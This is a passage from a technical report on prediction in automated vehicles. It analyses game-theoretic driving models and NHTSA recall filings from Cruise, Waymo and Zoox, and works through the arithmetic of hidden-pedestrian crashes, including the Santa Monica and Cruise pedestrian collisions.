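A planner that assumed strict rationality would turn in front of every prosocial driver, and in this example about one in 18 of them would not yield. The noisy model at least provides a probability that the planner can use to weigh waiting against the risk of a crash. Schwarting's team used a model of this form to learn its rewards. Like the evidence-accumulation models of crossing, the noisy model allows the same person to choose differently on two similar occasions, but it does not predict how long the decision takes.

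### Playing chicken with a cautious car

In the game of chicken, each player wants the other to give way but would rather give way than crash. Two studies applied it to automated vehicles in 2018. Adam Millard-Ball, in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, argued that because these vehicles avoid risk, pedestrians will be able to step out in front of them with impunity. Cities might become better places to walk, but the vehicles would be slow in busy streets and so might sell poorly. Charles Fox and colleagues, in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled the two sides approaching each other as a series of moves in which they can signal only by their positions. They found that the best strategy for each side includes a small chance of letting a collision happen, because a car that would never allow one has no way to make the other side yield.

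The pedestrian's side of the game takes one line of arithmetic. If waiting costs her *D* seconds, a collision is as bad for her as losing *C* seconds, and the car will fail to yield with probability *q*, she should go when

*q* × *C* < *D*

If the car is certain to yield, *q* is zero and she always goes, exploiting the car as predicted. But suppose waiting takes 5 seconds and she counts a collision as equal to waiting 100,000 seconds (28 hours), which is surely too low for a serious one. She should then go only if *q* is below 1 in 20,000, so even a very small risk is enough to keep her on the kerb.

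She also cannot learn from her own crossings that the risk is that small. Even if 1,000 automated vehicles have all yielded to her, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, 60 times her limit. She needs better evidence, such as seeing this particular car slow down, or she can test the car more safely by putting one foot in the road where she can still step back. No planner can remove the risk at short range, because a car needs distance to stop.

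The evidence for the exploitation argument is mixed. Pedestrians mostly wait for human drivers, who often don't yield. The game predicts this, but so does a simple gap-acceptance rule. The hesitation seen around automated vehicles in the Versailles experiment goes against the argument's prediction, while answers to the Australian survey support it.

This evidence does not fairly test the long-run claim, because most of these people had little or no experience of cars that reliably stop. A better test would follow pedestrians for several years in a city with many robotaxis, such as San Francisco, and compare how often they step out in front of driverless and ordinary cars at similar speeds and distances. Until someone does this, there is little basis for designing a planner on the assumption that people will exploit it, and even less for making it drive less cautiously to discourage them.

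### Several equilibria and ambiguous motives

Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one side goes and the other yields, and neither would gain by changing its choice alone. In the third, both choose at random. If the car loses *D* seconds whenever it yields, and a collision is as bad for it as losing *C* seconds, the pedestrian in this equilibrium goes with probability *D*/*C*, which depends only on the car's losses. If the car treated collisions as ten times worse, the pedestrian would therefore step out a tenth as often, which is the opposite of exploitation. The exploitation argument depends on the further assumption that pedestrians know the car is committed to yielding.

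When a game has several equilibria, a program that solves it may return one while the person in the road is acting on another. The April 2026 survey of traffic models lists this among the difficulties of game-theoretic methods and proposes testing whether simulated drivers settle on realistic equilibria in unfamiliar conditions.

Motives are also hard to recover from behaviour. A driver who yields may be generous, or yielding may have barely delayed her. Someone with a φ of 20° who loses 2 seconds to save another driver 6 makes the same choice as someone with a φ of 10° who loses 1 second for the same saving. In the noisy model, doubling every utility and halving *β* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can separate the two. The difficulty of recovering motives also casts doubt on the Highway 101 finding that merging drivers are more competitive than others. A merging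 driver is running out of lane and has to push in. Unless the reward function fully captures that pressure, her estimated φ will reflect it as well as her motives.

Observing the same driver in different situations would help distinguish between rival explanations of their behaviour, but an automated vehicle usually has only one short encounter. This ambiguity doesn't harm forecasts as long as the situation resembles the training data, because the explanations then predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ when the driver's incentives change, as they would if the automated vehicle made an unusual manoeuvre.

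In game-theoretic models, as in joint forecasting, the number of possible combinations of paths grows rapidly with the number of road users, which makes the models computationally demanding. Comparing paths only in pairs avoids most of this growth but omits situations in which three road users must coordinate their movements.

### Games built around learned forecasters

Recent methods use learning to supply what game models lack, such as realistic candidate paths and reward functions. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a merging model in which a neural network learns drivers' rewards from recorded traffic and a further layer computes a Nash equilibrium. GameFormer, a learned forecaster and planner, builds level-*k* reasoning into its network. To save computation, *Trajectory Entropy* (2025) adds a check after the first level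 and adjusts the depth of reasoning for each road user. It treats road users whose forecasts are fairly certain at that point as settled.

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, place a forecaster and a planner inside the game. Their method, BIBeR, works as follows:

1. A forecaster predicts five paths over four seconds for each nearby road user separately, with probabilities.
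2. A planner generates 128 candidate paths for the ego vehicle.
3. For each road user in turn, starting with the ego vehicle, the program scores every path for progress, comfort and conflicts with the others' likely paths. It multiplies the path's weight by e^(*cR*), where *R* is the score and *c* a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. It repeats the third step ten times.

The confidence *c* rises if the game's forecasts have recently matched a road user's movements better than the original forecasts did, and falls if they have matched worse. Suppose the forecaster gives an oncoming driver a 30% chance of slowing, and slowing scores 1 point higher than driving on, given the ego vehicle's likely path. One round with *c* at 1 raises the chance to 54%. With *c* at 0.2, the chance rises only to 34%, so the forecast for a driver who has not been cooperating stays close to the original. This is a sensible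 way to treat the inattentive driver on the ramp, provided the vehicle has watched her for long enough.

The team tested BIBeR in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, with other cars controlled by a learned model of human driving. The comparison is with SPDM, the planner that generates BIBeR's candidate paths, which chooses among them by assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. Scores run from 0 to 100:

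| Test set | SPDM alone | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| 30 lane changes | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Selected hard cases | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| Random sample | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| 1,118 mostly routine scenes | 88.5 | 87.4 |

The method helped with lane changes, where the vehicle needs others to make room, and did slightly worse in routine traffic. With only thirty scenes, two going from complete failure to a perfect score would account for the whole gain. BIBeR also differs from SPDM in using a learned forecaster, so some of the gain may come from the forecaster rather than the game.

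In another experiment, Distelzweig and colleagues replaced the separate forecasts with a joint forecast, and BIBeR's score on 80 difficult scenes, this time with rule-based traffic, fell from 55.6 to 49.4. They explain that a joint forecast already settles who goes first, whereas separate forecasts let the game pick the equilibrium that best suits the ego vehicle. Picking this way raises the score in simulation, but on a real street it could mean assuming that the other driver will give way, with only the confidence estimate to correct the assumption if it is wrong.

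Speed is also a problem. With ten rounds, the total computing time was 257 milliseconds, apparently for each planning step, while the simulator replans every 100 milliseconds. Forecasting and generating paths took 172 milliseconds of that, before the game began. Stopping after three rounds would save about 60 milliseconds and lower the score on the random sample with rule-based traffic by less than half a point.

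The 2026 survey recommends learning the utilities and the spread of reasoning depths from driving data. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) also addresses calibration. If the calibration relies on recordings of human drivers, distribution shift remains a problem.

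## Recalls after a vehicle's movement was predicted wrongly

Between August 2022 and May 2025, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox filed five safety recalls with NHTSA whose stated problem was at least partly a wrong prediction of another road user's movement. A manufacturer files a recall report after determining that its product has a safety defect, according to NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026). Owners of ordinary cars may then have to wait for a repair, although nearly 80% of vehicle recalls have a final remedy within 60 days. In these five cases, the companies owned every affected vehicle and had already replaced the software when they filed, so the recalls are useful mainly as a public record of what went wrong.

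### A speeding car in a right-turn lane

On 3 June 2022 a driverless Cruise vehicle began an unprotected left turn as a car approached from the opposite direction. The car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the automated driving system predicted that the car would turn right, into the Cruise vehicle's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car then left the right-turn lane, continued straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise vehicle.

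The car's lane supported the forecast of a right turn, but its speed was evidence against it. On a curve with a 10-metre radius, a brisk sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² allows a speed of √(4 × 10) = 6.3 metres per second, or 14 mph. Slowing to that from 40 mph at 4 m/s² takes about 35 metres. If the car came much closer to the turn than that without braking, a right turn was becoming unlikely, whatever the lane markings. Cruise doesn't give the car's distance from the turn, so its account doesn't show whether the forecast was still reasonable when its vehicle braked.

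The police found the other driver most at fault, but Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where it operated. On 6 July it released software that it said made better predictions in conditions like these, then gradually reintroduced the turns. Cruise says the new version would have avoided the collision by choosing a different path, but it does not describe that path. The recall covered 80 vehicles.

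### How braking put the vehicle in the way

Cruise reports no failure to detect the oncoming car or its lane. The forecast was wrong, but the collision also depended on how the planner responded to it. Braking in the middle of the turn was safe in only one of the two possible futures:

| Cruise vehicle's action | Other car turns right | Other car goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Avoids a front-end collision | Stands in the car's way |
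| Keeps going | Risks a front-end collision | May clear the junction in time |

Let *p* be the probability that the other car turns right, *T* the harm of a front-end collision and *S* the harm of being hit while standing in the junction. If each wrong choice leads to a collision, braking is better when

*p* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *S*

If the front-end collision is twice as harmful, braking is better whenever *p*, the probability of a right turn, is above one third. A planner given a forecast of 50% for each future would therefore also have braked. Better prediction would have changed the decision at that point only if it had put the probability of a right turn below one third.

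Cruise says that the ADS had to decide between two risks and chose the one with less potential for a serious collision. That may fairly describe the moment of braking, but waiting before the turn would have been safer. If the vehicle needed four seconds to clear the junction, a car at 40 mph would cover 72 metres in that time. Cruise does not explain why its vehicle began the turn. The planner may already have been using a prediction that the other car would slow down and turn right, in which case the same wrong prediction contributed to both the turn and the braking.

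Cruise also does not explain why the other driver suddenly changed lanes. The driver may have been trying to steer behind the Cruise vehicle, which had just stopped ahead, and this would fit an impact at the right rear. If so, the Cruise vehicle's braking helped cause the lane change that made its forecast wrong.

### A bus whose front section was out of sight

On 23 March 2023 an articulated San Francisco city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise vehicle. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) states that the automated driving system at first detected both sections, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front one. Shortly afterwards the bus began to slow. The system predicted that the front section, which it could no longer see, would continue forward and that the rear would follow.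 The vehicle braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. The collision damaged the vehicle's front fender but injured nobody.

The rear of the bus, which the car was about to hit, was in view. If the bus was moving at 8 metres per second and slowed at 1.5 m/s², then after two seconds its rear would have been 3 metres short of where a steady speed would have taken it. A constant-velocity forecast, recalculated from the rear section's latest movements, would have reflected the slowing almost at once. Because the two sections are joined, the front must also be slowing if the rear is, but Cruise's software seems to have used the joint only to predict the rear from the front. In this encounter, a forecaster that treated the bus as a single rigid box would probably have done better than one that accounted for the joint.

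Cruise installed a correction on all its vehicles within two days and recalled 300 units of the software. It traced the fault to an update released on 12 January, ten weeks before the collision. Cruise vehicles met similar buses every day, but the company says the collision required an unusual combination of positions, speed and timing, in which the bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view.

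### Two collisions with the same towed pickup

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, but the pickup was at an angle and stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo vehicle approached from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and caused no injuries, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

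Waymo says that its ADS may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion, but does not say what it predicted. One likely explanation is that the forecast followed the pickup's heading. A car on its own wheels moves roughly in the direction it points, but a towed car may not. If the pickup pointed 15 degrees away from its direction of travel and was moving at 10 metres per second, a forecast along its heading would have been 5.2 metres off to one side after two seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. Alternatively, the software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck, as a trailer normally does. Either forecast could have shown the lane clearing. A constant-velocity forecast would have correctly predicted that the pickup would keep moving in a straight line while pointing at an angle to it.

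The second collision illustrates a risk of using the same software throughout a fleet. Two vehicles with identical software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, and in this case the first collision did not prevent the second. Human drivers differ in what they notice and expect, so one driver's mistake is a poor predictor of the next driver's.

Waymo updated its fleet between 20 December and 12 January. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA five times before deciding in February to file a report covering 444 vehicles.

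### Braking for someone behind

In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after three reports of Cruise vehicles that braked hard when another road user approached quickly from behind, and were then hit. Each vehicle had a safety driver on board. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), which covered 1,194 vehicles, lists three possible causes: the automated driving system could mispredict the immediate path of a road user close behind, its sensors could become less precise when someone was very near, or it could react wrongly to an unrelated risk ahead. Cruise does not say how often each cause occurred or describe the individual collisions, so it is unknown how much of the problem was due to prediction.

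NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the agency's investigation, lists 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes to which Cruise vehicles contributed. Four of those crashes caused injury and involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA counted braking events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the count does not show how often Cruise's vehicles braked by mistake.

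A separate recall by Zoox shows more clearly how a wrong prediction can lead to a crash. On 28 April 2024 in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. In its chronology, Zoox says the ADS "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard. The motorcycle then hit the vehicle. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another Zoox test vehicle had braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle had hit it from behind. NHTSA (2025) lists 258 affected units.

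When two vehicles travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, that is 10 metres. A motorcyclist 5 metres behind can avoid a vehicle that brakes hard to a stop only by steering around it. A close follower therefore makes needless braking more harmful. If missing a hazard is then only four times as harmful as a needless hard stop, the threshold for braking rises from the 1% of the earlier example to 20%.

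Cruise changed its perception, prediction and planning software during 2023 and while its operations were paused after its October 2023 crash with a pedestrian. It presented data to NHTSA indicating that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers did. In July 2024 NHTSA asked Cruise to file a recall so that the agency could close its investigation.

### A car that stopped at the edge of the lane

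On 8 April 2025 a car was edging out of a driveway in Las Vegas as an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi approached, apparently at more than 40 mph. The ADS predicted that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. According to Zoox's account, reported by David Shepardson of Reuters, the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the car stopped to yield and stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but too late to avoid hitting it. No one was injured.

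Zoox calls the error an "inaccurately confident prediction" in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). Confidence matters here because steering right would avoid the car only if it kept moving, while braking early would help whether or not it stopped. Suppose hitting the car is a hundred times as harmful as braking needlessly. Steering right is then better only if the car has less than a 1% chance of stopping. Drivers often creep out of a driveway because they are looking for traffic and are ready to stop, so an estimate that low would be hard to justify. Uber's software had planned a similar manoeuvre in Tempe, toward the side Herzberg was walking to.

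Zoox's simulations and analysis indicated that the problem would occur only above 40 mph. This is probably because a slower vehicle can still stop after the forecast proves wrong. If the mistake becomes clear when the vehicle is 25 metres from the car and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, the vehicle has to decelerate at 8.1 m/s² to stop in time from 40 mph, but at only 4.3 m/s² from 30 mph.

Zoox suspended all driverless driving after the collision. Two days later it resumed in areas with maximum speeds below 40 mph, and by 17 April it had installed new software on all 270 affected vehicles. Zoox does not say whether the update made the forecasts less confident or made the planner rely on them less.

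### The assumptions that failed

The filings on Cruise's hard braking are too general to identify a failed assumption. In the other four cases, the vehicle's sensors could observe something that should have cast doubt on the forecast:

| Case | What the forecast apparently relied on | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | Drivers obey lane markings | The car was doing 40 mph in a right-turn lane |
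| Cruise, bus | The rear section follows the front, which is still moving | The rear section was slowing |
| Waymo, towed pickup | A vehicle moves along its heading, or a towed one falls in behind | The pickup kept moving at an angle |
| Zoox, driveway | The car would almost certainly pull out | It was edging forward |

These assumptions fail for different reasons. Drivers can disobey a lane marking at any moment, so forecasts have to allow for illegal movements, just as they needed to allow for jaywalking in Tempe. The error with the bus was to infer the movement of its visible half from its hidden half, although the physical link between them held. A vehicle normally moves in the direction it faces because of how its wheels roll, but a tow truck can pull it in another direction by dragging or lifting them. Too much confidence can make any forecast unreliable, even one that ranks the possible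 outcomes in the right order.

As a safeguard, the system could compare its recent forecasts with what it then measures, and rely on them less as the errors grow. The BIBeR planner adjusts its confidence in other drivers' cooperation in this way. With the illustrative figures above, the forecast for the bus would have been 0.75 metres off after one second, and a forecast along the pickup's axis would have been 2.6 metres off, so such a check might have detected both errors in time.

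It would have helped less with the car in the right-turn lane or the one in the driveway, because both could match the forecast until shortly before the collision. In cases like these, the forecast has to include the less likely movement from the start, and the planner has to keep an action available that is safe whether the car makes that movement or the more likely one.

### Prediction, perception and planning

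An error that a company attributes to prediction may begin at an earlier stage of the driving system. Cruise's ADS misjudged what the front of the bus was doing before it mispredicted what the bus would do next, so an engineer could reasonably call this a tracking error. In the Zoox collision, the confident forecast became dangerous because the planner chose a manoeuvre that depended on it.

Other recalls do not involve a wrong forecast of a road user's path, even when the resulting behaviour looks similar from outside. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a perception failure in which a stopped vehicle could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes 62 occasions on which Zoox vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily. Zoox attributes these to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes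 of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic, a mixture of classification and planning errors.

As of December 2026, Zoox's recall over the car in the driveway appears to be the most recent one explicitly attributed to a wrong prediction. Recalls in 2026 have concerned other problems. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers vehicles that entered freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo also filed a recall report over flooded roads, and Zoox filed one over heavy smoke that its software might not detect.

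The closest later case is Avride, whose cars carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. In May, NHTSA opened an investigation after 16 crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency had watched videos in which Avride's cars changed lanes into neighbouring vehicles or failed to slow for vehicles entering the lane ahead. In August the company recalled the software on 223 vehicles. It wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the ADS could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The wording resembles Zoox's, but Avride's refers to confidence in the vehicle's own manoeuvre. Avride's remedy was to restrict lane changes, which suggests a planning problem, but its description does not rule out that the software expected the neighbouring vehicle to make room.

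In November Waymo recalled software that could respond wrongly to people directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a vehicle followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. As with the bus, the ADS had to keep accounting for someone it could no longer see, but the article does not mention prediction.

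### Recall filings as evidence

The companies wrote nearly all of these accounts themselves. Their admissions of fault are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a fault, and the descriptions of the bus and the towed pickup are specific enough for the mechanism to make sense. Their claims that an error was rare, reasonable or fully corrected deserve more caution, because such claims protect the company's reputation and the filings do not include the data needed to check them.

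Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, but one event is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 5 million. Even at the reported rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each made 20 such turns a day would have an incident about every six days.

The figure also combines how often the situation arises with how often the software fails in it. If a speeding car went straight from a right-turn lane in one of every 10,000 turns, Cruise's vehicles would have met about 12 of them, and one collision in 12 encounters is a high failure rate. The towed pickup is a stronger example, because the software failed in both encounters that Waymo describes, even if tow trucks seldom pull vehicles at such an angle. After the bus collision, Cruise also noted that its vehicles had driven over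 a million miles without a driver. But the faulty software had been in use for only ten weeks, so the earlier miles provide no evidence about it.

Recalls are also not a representative sample of prediction errors. A wrong forecast that harms nobody will usually go unreported, and whether a reported one leads to a recall depends partly on discussions with the regulator. Cruise called its left-turn filing voluntary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the longer version of the same filing, adds that NHTSA had suggested the recall and that Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Zoox told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, its hard-braking incidents did not amount to a defect, but then filed anyway. A company that readily reports minor errors will also have more recalls than one that doesn't. The five recalls therefore cannot show which company predicts best or whether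 prediction has improved.

Companies can also fix software without a recall. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman asks how many quick fixes have never become public because they led to neither a recall nor a big news story. He also questions how well Waymo validates such fixes.

Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its vehicles could stop for a school bus and then move off before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or withdrawn its stop arm. By then, the company had updated its whole fleet to fix the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

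## Pedestrians who are hidden or move unexpectedly

A predictor can only forecast the movements of people the vehicle has detected. A child hidden between two parked vans has no tracking history and no forecast, but she may be in the lane half a second after she comes into view. Other pedestrians are in plain sight but move in ways the predictor did not forecast. An automated vehicle can prepare for both by driving slowly enough, or keeping far enough away, to stop if someone appears where it did not predict anyone.

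### Planning for someone who may not be there

The planner can account for pedestrians its sensors cannot see. Lidar and cameras show that some parts of the street are empty, and any other space large enough to hold a person may contain one. The system places a hypothetical pedestrian at the edge of each hidden space, with an assumed speed. It can also use earlier observations to rule out some hidden positions. If a space was empty one second ago, anyone there now must have come from another hidden place within a second's run.

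The next step is to work out how soon she could be in the way. Let *w* be the distance from the side of the parked car to the strip of road that the vehicle will pass over, and *u* the speed at which she runs. She reaches the strip *w*/*u* seconds after she comes into view. A vehicle at speed *v*, with a response delay *r* and deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

*vr* + *v*² / 2*a*

to stop. If she appears when the vehicle is farther away than that, it stops in time. If she appears when it is closer than about *v* × *w*/*u*, its front has passed before she gets there, though she may still run into its side. The vehicle is exposed at the distances in between. There are none if

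*v* ≤ 2*a*(*w*/*u* − *r*)

Suppose a child runs out at 3 metres per second and the parked car is 1.5 metres from the vehicle's path, so that she arrives after 0.5 seconds. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s², the results at two approach speeds are:

| | 25 mph | 15 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 11.2 m | 4.8 m |
| Distance at which the front passes before she arrives | 5.6 m | 3.4 m |
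| Length of road on which the vehicle is exposed | 5.6 m | 1.5 m |
| Highest speed at which it could hit her | 21 mph | 11 mph |

Slowing to 15 mph makes a collision less likely and less severe, but does not rule it out. The formula gives the highest speed that would rule it out as 2 × 8 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 3.2 metres per second, or 7 mph. Moving over can help as much as slowing down. One more metre between the vehicle and the parked car raises the limit from 7 to 19 mph. The limit also depends heavily on how fast the pedestrian is assumed to move. With the original 1.5 metres of clearance, it is about 28 mph for an adult who walks out at 1.4 metres per second.

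No taxi service could pass every parked car at 7 mph, so the planner has to set the speed based on how likely it is that someone is hidden behind one. Driving 100 metres at 15 mph instead of 25 takes 6 seconds longer. If hitting a child is a million times as harmful as that delay, and slowing would prevent the collision, slowing is worthwhile whenever the chance that a child runs out is above one in a million.

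### Signs that someone may be hidden

Some visible cues can make it much more likely that a hidden pedestrian will enter the road. A crossing guard works where and when children cross. A double-parked car blocks the view, and someone may be about to get out of it. A stopped school bus also blocks the view, and the children getting off may have to cross the road.

Suppose that on ordinary streets, a child is about to run out from beside one parked car in a million. If the combination of a crossing guard, children on the pavement and double-parked cars is a thousand times as common when a child is about to run out as when none is, seeing all three raises the chance to about one in a thousand. A developer has to estimate this factor for the three signs together, because they usually have the same cause, the start or end of the school day, and multiplying a separate factor for each would overstate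 the risk.

People in parked cars can also move unexpectedly. On 17 January 2026 a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door as the driver opened it, and may have slightly injured the driver's hand. Zoox said that the door opened suddenly and that contact was unavoidable. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have moved over or slowed down beforehand, expecting the door to open because, for instance, someone had just parked in a busy shopping street. Zoox has not released video that would help answer this.

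### The Santa Monica crash

Six days later, a Waymo vehicle struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the school and the vehicle. After dropping off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 am, the vehicle turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and quickly crossed the road, passing between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo vehicle braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

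The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB does not give the vehicle's speed inside that zone. The vehicle could have left the zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17 mph, so the later speed does not show that it had been speeding in the zone.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB's later account places the SUV in a queue at a stop sign. If the NTSB is right, the SUV itself was a weaker sign that a child might appear, since people seldom get out of cars waiting at a stop sign. But parents outside a school may well let their children out in a queue, and the vehicle had just dropped off a passenger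 at the same school.

NHTSA is examining whether the vehicle drove cautiously enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. The agency asked Waymo how its vehicles detect children and groups of children, and requested video showing the vehicle's planned paths and its forecasts for other road users, according to Waymo's reply. The forecasts may explain little about the seconds before the girl came into view. To understand those seconds, investigators need to know whether the planner allowed for people hidden from the vehicle's sensors.

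### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement does not name the paper describing the model or show the calculation, and the NTSB has not published an impact speed. Koopman links the claim to Waymo's NIEON model, which simulates an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict.

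The claim is plausible if the difference comes from reaction time. A vehicle braking at 8 m/s² travels 3.2 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, and 1.2 metres while slowing from 17 to 14 mph. At 17 mph, it covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second. A person who braked equally hard but started a quarter of a second later than Waymo's vehicle would therefore have hit the girl at 14 mph.

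Koopman objects that such a model takes the approach speed as given and measures only what happens once the child is visible, not whether the driver should already have slowed. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He argues that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release video showing, among other things, what the child was doing before she emerged.

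Waymo's figures support the view that approach speed mattered. A vehicle still moving at 6 mph needs less than half a metre to stop. With the girl appearing at the same distance, a 0.3-second delay and the same braking, a vehicle travelling at 16 mph instead of 17 would have stopped just short of her. The slower-reacting human in Waymo's comparison would have stopped in time from about 13 mph. The girl was also crossing from the vehicle's left to its right and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. A vehicle arriving slightly later might have missed her.

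It is less clear how fast a careful driver would have gone. Koopman does not give a speed, and a safe one is easy to choose after a crash. Measurements of how fast attentive people drive along 24th Street during drop-off would make the comparison fairer, because they would reflect the caution people show before a child appears. As of December 2026, neither agency appears to have published a conclusion about the cause.

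### The pedestrian whom another car threw into Cruise's path

The pedestrian in Cruise's crash of 2 October 2023 was in view most of the time. A driverless Cruise vehicle and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco at night. When the light turned green, both drove toward a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman entered the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal, walked through the Cruise vehicle's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise vehicle.

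Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent:

| Seconds before the Cruise vehicle hit her | Event | Cruise vehicle's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| 7.7 | The ADS predicts that she will cross its lane | Accelerating |
| 5.3 | She leaves its lane | 13.5 |
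| 4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | Accelerating |
| 4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Accelerating |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| 0.78 | She enters the Cruise vehicle's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| 0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise vehicle hits her | 18.6 |

The first forecast was correct, since she left the lane before the vehicle arrived. But the vehicle relied on that forecast and more than doubled its speed while she was still in front of it. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise protect them.

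The system also had forecasts for the woman and the Nissan, 1.9 seconds before they collided, that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. A planner that checks only its own vehicle's path against everyone else's would miss a collision between two others. Forecasting their paths jointly might not have helped either, because developers usually treat overlapping paths as a sign of an unrealistic forecast, and a system that discarded such forecasts would have lost the correct one.

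### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Cruise's staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Koopman cites. In a blog post reproduced in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023), Cruise called the crash an exceedingly rare event that neither its driving nor its simulations had included. It said its vehicle had responded within 460 milliseconds of the pedestrian being thrown into its path, faster than most human drivers.

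According to Koopman, Exponent thought a reasonable human driver could not have reacted as fast as a machine could. But it also found that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation, and that the system contributed to the crash by failing to anticipate that the pedestrian might re-enter its lane. It calculated that the vehicle would have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

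Koopman argues that the Cruise vehicle should have become cautious earlier. The woman had stopped in a traffic lane, and another car, a Nissan, had hit her and then braked hard. Even before the impact, she might have seen the Nissan and run back toward the pavement, across the Cruise vehicle's path.

The speeds in Koopman's timeline make it possible to estimate how hard the vehicle would have had to brake to stop before the point of impact, again allowing a delay of 0.3 seconds:

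| Start of response | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| When the Nissan hits her | 23 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| When she separates from the Nissan, 1.17 seconds before impact | 10 m | 4.4 m/s² |
| When she enters the Cruise vehicle's lane | 6.6 m | 8.3 m/s² |

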